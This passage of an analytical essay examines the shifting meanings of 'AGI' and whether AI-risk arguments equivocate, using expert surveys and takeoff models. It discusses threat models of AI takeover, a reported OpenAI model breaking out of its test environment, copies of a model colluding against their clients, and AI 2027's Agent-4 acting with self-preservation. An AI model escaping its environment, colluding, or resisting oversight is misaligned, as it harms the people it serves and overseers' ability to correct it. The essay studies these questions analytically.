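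On any of these measures, "recursive self-improvement" now refers to something Yudkowsky would have placed before the takeoff. The term has become looser, whereas "AGI" had earlier picked up extra meanings among risk writers. A reader who takes Kavukcuoglu's remark in the 2002 sense will think the runaway has begun, but the evidence from his own company suggests it has not.

Progress has come from hardware as well as software. In early 2025 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the computing power used in notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance to roughly a third each year. An informal estimate from Anthropic adds another threefold gain a year from improvements made after the main training. On these figures, software contributed about ninefold a year and hardware 4.5-fold,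 so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would lose much of its usual growth.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Algorithms are easier to copy than chip factories, so it matters how long a developer stays ahead. In September 2026 Google's Argon scored 53 on an index of model intelligence, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model above its smaller "Flash" class, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* had recently put Google's odds of regaining the state of the art at zero. Argon's score shows that a large developer can recover from a position that well-informed observers consider hopeless, although drawing level with OpenAI is not quite the same as leading the field.

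The tie between Argon and Astra is evidence that no developer has yet left the others behind, although some company could be keeping a much stronger model to itself. The tie is much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI does all the research. Suppose two companies automate their research three months apart and neither learns anything from the other. In the model behind the table of returns, the leader's software is twice as good as its rival's when the rival starts. By the time the leader's software has improved a thousandfold, its advantage has shrunk to about 15% if $r$ is 0.8, but has grown to sixfold if $r$ is 1.2 and to nearly 300-fold if $r$ is 3.6. Nobody has measured $r$ well enough to say how much a three-month lead would matter.

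Leaks would shrink the larger of these leads, as in Hanson's argument. Chips also matter, because the work a company's AIs can do depends on both hardware and software. A rival with six times as many chips could match a leader whose software was six times as good. A 300-fold software advantage would be much harder to offset with more chips, but the leader would still need a way to turn it into control over factories, armies or governments.

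## What the strategic-actor sense assumed, and whether the argument equivocates

An argument equivocates if a key word changes meaning from one premise to the next. The charge against the early writers on AI risk would be that they showed AGI was coming in one of the modest senses, but dangerous in the strategic-actor sense. Their careful texts mostly avoid this, because they argue separately for self-improvement, goals and power. The mistake appears when somebody shortens the argument, especially when a forecast of machines that can do people's jobs turns into a forecast of a machine that can take over the world.

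The table lists six assumptions and whether each sense of AGI requires them.

| Assumption | Research-programme sense | Economic sense | Strategic-actor sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | No, though some researchers included it | No | Yes |
| Accelerating returns | No | No | Not by definition, but a rapid rise depends on it |
| One system | No, though tests usually score one system at a time | No, many programs could share the work | Yes |
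| Stable, wide-ranging goals | No, only goals within each task | No, the employer sets the tasks | Yes |
| Gains kept from rivals | No | No | Yes, at least until the system is dominant |
| No time for correction | No | No | Not by definition, but otherwise people could prevent the takeover |

A machine that improved itself at a steady pace and took power after forty years would still be a strategic actor, even if people had plenty of time to stop it. Most of the early writers also expected a fast rise and little warning, but they needed separate arguments for both.

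The research-programme sense is slightly more demanding than a column of "no" answers suggests. Goertzel's definition, which jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* quotes, also requires some self-understanding and self-control, but an office assistant that detects when it can't answer a question and looks up the answer would satisfy most of that requirement.

The row on goals contains a further ambiguity. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that "goal-directedness" is a vague concept and may not mean the same thing throughout the argument. A sales program that works towards a quarterly target has a goal, and companies will pay for one, but the goal of Omohundro's chess robot covers every game it will ever play. Demand for sales programs is poor evidence that anyone will end up with a machine like Omohundro's robot.

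### The argument with its premises filled in

1. Somebody will build AGI by date T.
2. The AGI will be able to redesign itself.
3. Each improvement will make the next one come sooner, so the AGI will be far more capable than humanity soon after T.
4. It will be one system and not a population of separate ones.
5. It will have lasting goals that control of the world would serve.
6. It will keep its improvements from its rivals.
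7. It will turn its lead into control before people can correct it.
8. So one system will gain decisive power soon after T.

Suppose "AGI" has the strategic-actor sense throughout the argument. Then it is true by definition that an AGI can redesign itself, is a single system and has lasting goals. Much of the rest of the argument is nearly true by definition too, because the definition includes the ability to gain power. But the difficulty is now in the first premise, which predicts a machine with all of these properties, so evidence about T has to be evidence about that machine. Even then, a system that can gain power may not do so, just as the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to rule the world.

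If "AGI" is used in the research-programme sense, the first premise is much easier to support, and T might be quite early. Every later premise is then a bridging premise. AIXI, for example, gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure without redesigning itself or having any goal outside the test.

The economic sense gives more support to the premise about self-redesign. AI research is paid work, so a machine that can do *all* paid work can do AI research. If it can do only *most* paid work, AI research might be one of the exceptions. Even a machine that can do all paid work could build better AIs without redesigning itself, as in Drexler's pool of services. The definition doesn't help settle the other bridging premises, which need quite different kinds of evidence from one another. Data on research productivity bear on accelerating returns, for example, but experiments on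 trained models would be a better guide to lasting goals.

### The same charge against "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon raised an objection of this form against Bostrom's argument, except that the word they say changes meaning is "intelligence". They argue that if the claim about superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis use different notions of intelligence, the argument is invalid, and if both use the same notion, at least one of them is false. They add that AI with merely instrumental intelligence could still do great damage if people design or use it badly.

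The mathematician Häggström (2021) accepted that Müller and Cannon's reconstruction captures an important part of the way many researchers think, but he defended the argument. Müller and Cannon expect a generally intelligent machine to reflect on its goals and seek ethical coherence. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, a review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives a good reply, which is that some people in history had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without such reflection changing their goals.

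Bales and colleagues also suggest a repair. The argument depends on a machine being very good at the particular tasks that help it gain power, such as developing weapons or spreading misinformation, and they propose calling this "supercapability". The same repair works for "AGI". The first premise could refer to "a machine that can do most jobs", and a later one to "a machine that can improve AI faster than everyone else combined". This would make it harder to mistake evidence for the first claim for evidence for the second.

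An argument can also go wrong without any of its words changing meaning. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "switcheroo" in which writers defend the claim that a highly intelligent machine *could* have almost any goal, and then make hostile AI sound more likely than that claim warrants. It is easy to make a similar mistake with the premise that AGI will be able to redesign itself, by treating what it could do as what it will do.

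### Reading a date for jobs as a date for danger

An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom shows why it matters to keep the senses apart. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the answers of 170 people, most of them computer scientists, to questions asked in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence". The survey used the economic sense, defining the term as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave such a machine a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

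Respondents also estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. The table gives each group's median estimates under the label "superintelligence".

| Group | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
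| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of about 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The overall date of 2040 matches the one given by people at the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The other three groups chose 2048 or 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts in AI. The averages also leave out anyone who answered "never". Twenty-eight people, or 16.5%, thought the chance would never reach 90%, and including them would make the 2075 date later.

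Someone who remembers only "a 50% chance by 2040", and who thinks of AGI as a machine that takes over, will conclude that there is an even chance of a takeover by 2040. The respondents' other answers suggest something very different. If we multiply the medians, the chance that high-level machine intelligence arrives by 2040 *and* superintelligence follows within two years is

$$0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05$$

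or 5%, a tenth of the figure this reader has in mind. For the most-cited authors the same calculation gives 2.5%, with high-level machine intelligence arriving by 2050. This is rough, because the medians of two questions need not describe any one person's view, and an early arrival might make a fast takeoff more or less likely.

Even the 5% is for much less than a takeover. Bostrom's "fast" takeoff lasts days at most, so a two-year limit also includes much slower ones. The question was also about performance in professions, which many systems could share. The argument needs four more premises that the date doesn't cover: one system, lasting goals, gains kept from rivals, and no correction in time. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the 5% falls to about 2%. At even odds for each, it falls to 0.3%. I invented these odds to illustrate how much the date leaves out,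 and anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument into enough steps. The calculation also ignores slower routes to disaster.

Müller and Bostrom correctly reported that the experts they surveyed gave a low probability to a fast takeoff. Yet on average those experts put a 31% chance on the long-run impact being bad or extremely bad, so many of them evidently saw dangers that did not depend on superintelligence arriving within two years.

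Others have been less careful. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey unrelated to Karnofsky's series of the same name, reports Müller and Bostrom's finding that superintelligence would probably follow within 30 years. A footnote defines superintelligence as a high-level machine intelligence that recursively improves itself, but Müller and Bostrom's questions did not mention self-improvement. Their respondents had predicted that machines would greatly outperform people at their jobs. Under the footnote's definition, this becomes a prediction about something like seed AI.

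The survey is now mainly of historical interest. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and only 40% chose artificial neural networks, which now underlie all the leading systems.

### What newer surveys ask

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and their forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are about 70 years apart, but the wording may be the reason. Since two versions of the economic sense produced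 such different dates, it is hard to justify using either date for the strategic-actor sense.

Researchers' forecasts of when machines would be able to do every task had changed a lot, but their forecasts for the two years afterwards had hardly changed. The date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023 alone. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point was still 10%, as it had been in 2016 and in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

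Even that 10% may overstate how many expected an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording, which also counts AI that is "vastly cheaper" than people. A machine no better than an accountant might qualify if it worked for a thousandth of the price. A separate question presented the argument for a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and speeds up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Of the 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument was probably broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely, and the rest gave it about an even chance.

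The newest comparable survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (spring 2026), defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by then. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

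This definition does not involve self-improvement, lasting goals or power. The dates are also far from settled. Participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The two forecasts came from different people using different definitions, so the twenty-year gap does not show that either is wrong.

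Researchers can also ask about a bridging premise directly. METR (2025) reports a survey on whether AI would triple the growth rate of effective compute by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20% and superforecasters 8%. These forecasts are evidence about accelerating returns, which a date for AGI cannot provide. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) similarly covers harm in separate questions, many of which specify scenarios of AI progress. Experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050, but such an event need not involve a takeover.

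### Would anything happen on the day?

Even a correct date for AGI in the economic sense might not mark a sudden change. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no threshold of ability will have sudden effects. Everyone could see that the Manhattan Project had succeeded in building an atomic bomb, and the effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. They think a much better version of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and run code, might meet several definitions of AGI. It would be superhuman at chess, if only because it could download a chess program, but they think it would still fail badly at many real jobs.

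Their main reason is that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity and computers took decades to change the economy, because businesses had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think the definition in OpenAI's Charter describes the state of the world rather than a property of a machine. Whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. They conclude that people will be able to tell only in retrospect when AGI was built. If so, "soon after T" has no clear meaning in the economic sense, because nobody would know when to start counting.

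They reject several of the bridging premises too. They do not think any country could keep its AI methods secret for long, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, and they estimate that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025. They distinguish capability, the ability to solve set tasks, from power, the ability to change the world, and argue that people decide how much power an AI gets. They also write that AGI might arrive long before recursive self-improvement, "or vice versa".

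This is a strong case against treating the economic date as a turning point. It is weaker against the strategic actor, which would not have to wait for hospitals and insurers to reorganise. An AI company can use a new model in its own research within days. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research also has bottlenecks, such as computing costs and the need for real-world data. But they accept that they could be wrong, and they want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. Their point about power also assumes that AI stays within the access people give it, which the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment did not do. In 2025 they could give the example that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, but by late 2026 people could buy agents that browse the web and make purchases for them.

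### Four defences of the early usage

The early writers mostly argued for the bridging premises openly, which is the most obvious defence against the charge of equivocation. Chalmers and Bostrom gave separate arguments for the main steps, and Muehlhauser's 2013 definition was only about jobs. Müller and Bostrom left the term "artificial general intelligence" out of their questionnaire so that people would not associate it with a particular group or opinion. More recently, Bales and colleagues ask separately why AI would seek power, why it would succeed, why that would be a catastrophe and why anyone would build it. They treat the intelligence explosion as a second argument, which would explain where sufficiently capable systems might come from.

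So the best texts, which state their premises openly, do not equivocate. Those premises may still be false, and Bales and colleagues tell readers to look for plausibility, not proof. This defence also does not cover texts that use "AGI" as shorthand and leave the premises out. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people must solve Friendly AI before anyone creates AGI, readers had to supply the premises themselves, and those who knew "AGI" only as the name of a research goal had no way of knowing that any were missing.

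A more philosophical defence is that "AGI" named a thing whose nature people had yet to discover. People talked about water long before chemists found that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and that discovery did not change the meaning of the word. Perhaps the risk writers were likewise proposing a theory about what AGI would turn out to be. But nobody in 2008 had an AGI to examine, as the chemists had water. The nearest examples of general intelligence were humans, who cannot rewrite their own brains. The word therefore had to get its meaning from descriptions, which differed from one another.

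If self-improvement is a hypothesis about AGI, evidence can also count against it. By 2026 researchers could study systems with very broad abilities, and those systems improved because laboratories trained new ones, with people still directing much of the process. Later systems may be different, but this is evidence against the idea that self-improvement comes automatically with general ability.

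The third defence is that the worst case can be worth planning for even if it is unlikely, as with the overloaded trucks on Yudkowsky's bridge. A 2% chance of collapse would be unacceptable in a bridge, and even less acceptable in something that affects everyone. Müller and Bostrom similarly end their paper by calling for investigation of the risks, because they know of no compelling reason to think that AI progress will stop or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity. Bales and colleagues also mention theorists who think a catastrophe is unlikely but still worth studying.

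This is enough to justify precautions, whatever "AGI" means, but not to support a date or the claim that disaster is the default outcome. It also leaves open which disaster to prepare for. A government might send inspectors into a few laboratories to guard against a secret project that races ahead. Guarding against Christiano's gradual loss of control would require rules about what companies and police forces may hand over to AI, which a government might overlook if it had only the strategic actor in mind.

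Finally, many copies of one model might act as one agent. This defence best connects the economic sense with the strategic-actor sense, because the owners of a machine that can do most jobs will want to run many copies of it. Ngo argued that the copies could together gain power that no single copy has, a danger that Bales and colleagues call "supernumerosity". In *AI 2027*, the copies of Agent-4 come to behave as a group with something like an instinct for self-preservation.

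However, copies of a model can have opposing jobs. If a buyer and a seller use the same model to haggle over a house, one copy tries to lower the price and the other tries to raise it. The copies might secretly cooperate at their clients' expense, but their common origin does not show that they would. Researchers can test this by giving copies the chance to collude and measuring how often they do. The copies would also need a lasting goal to cooperate for, and people would have to miss the signs until it was too late.

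The number of developers also matters. If three companies' models each did a third of the world's work, and each model's copies cooperated with each other, there would be three powerful groups instead of one. The groups might make a deal, as the rival AIs do in one ending of *AI 2027*, or each might report the others to the people in charge.
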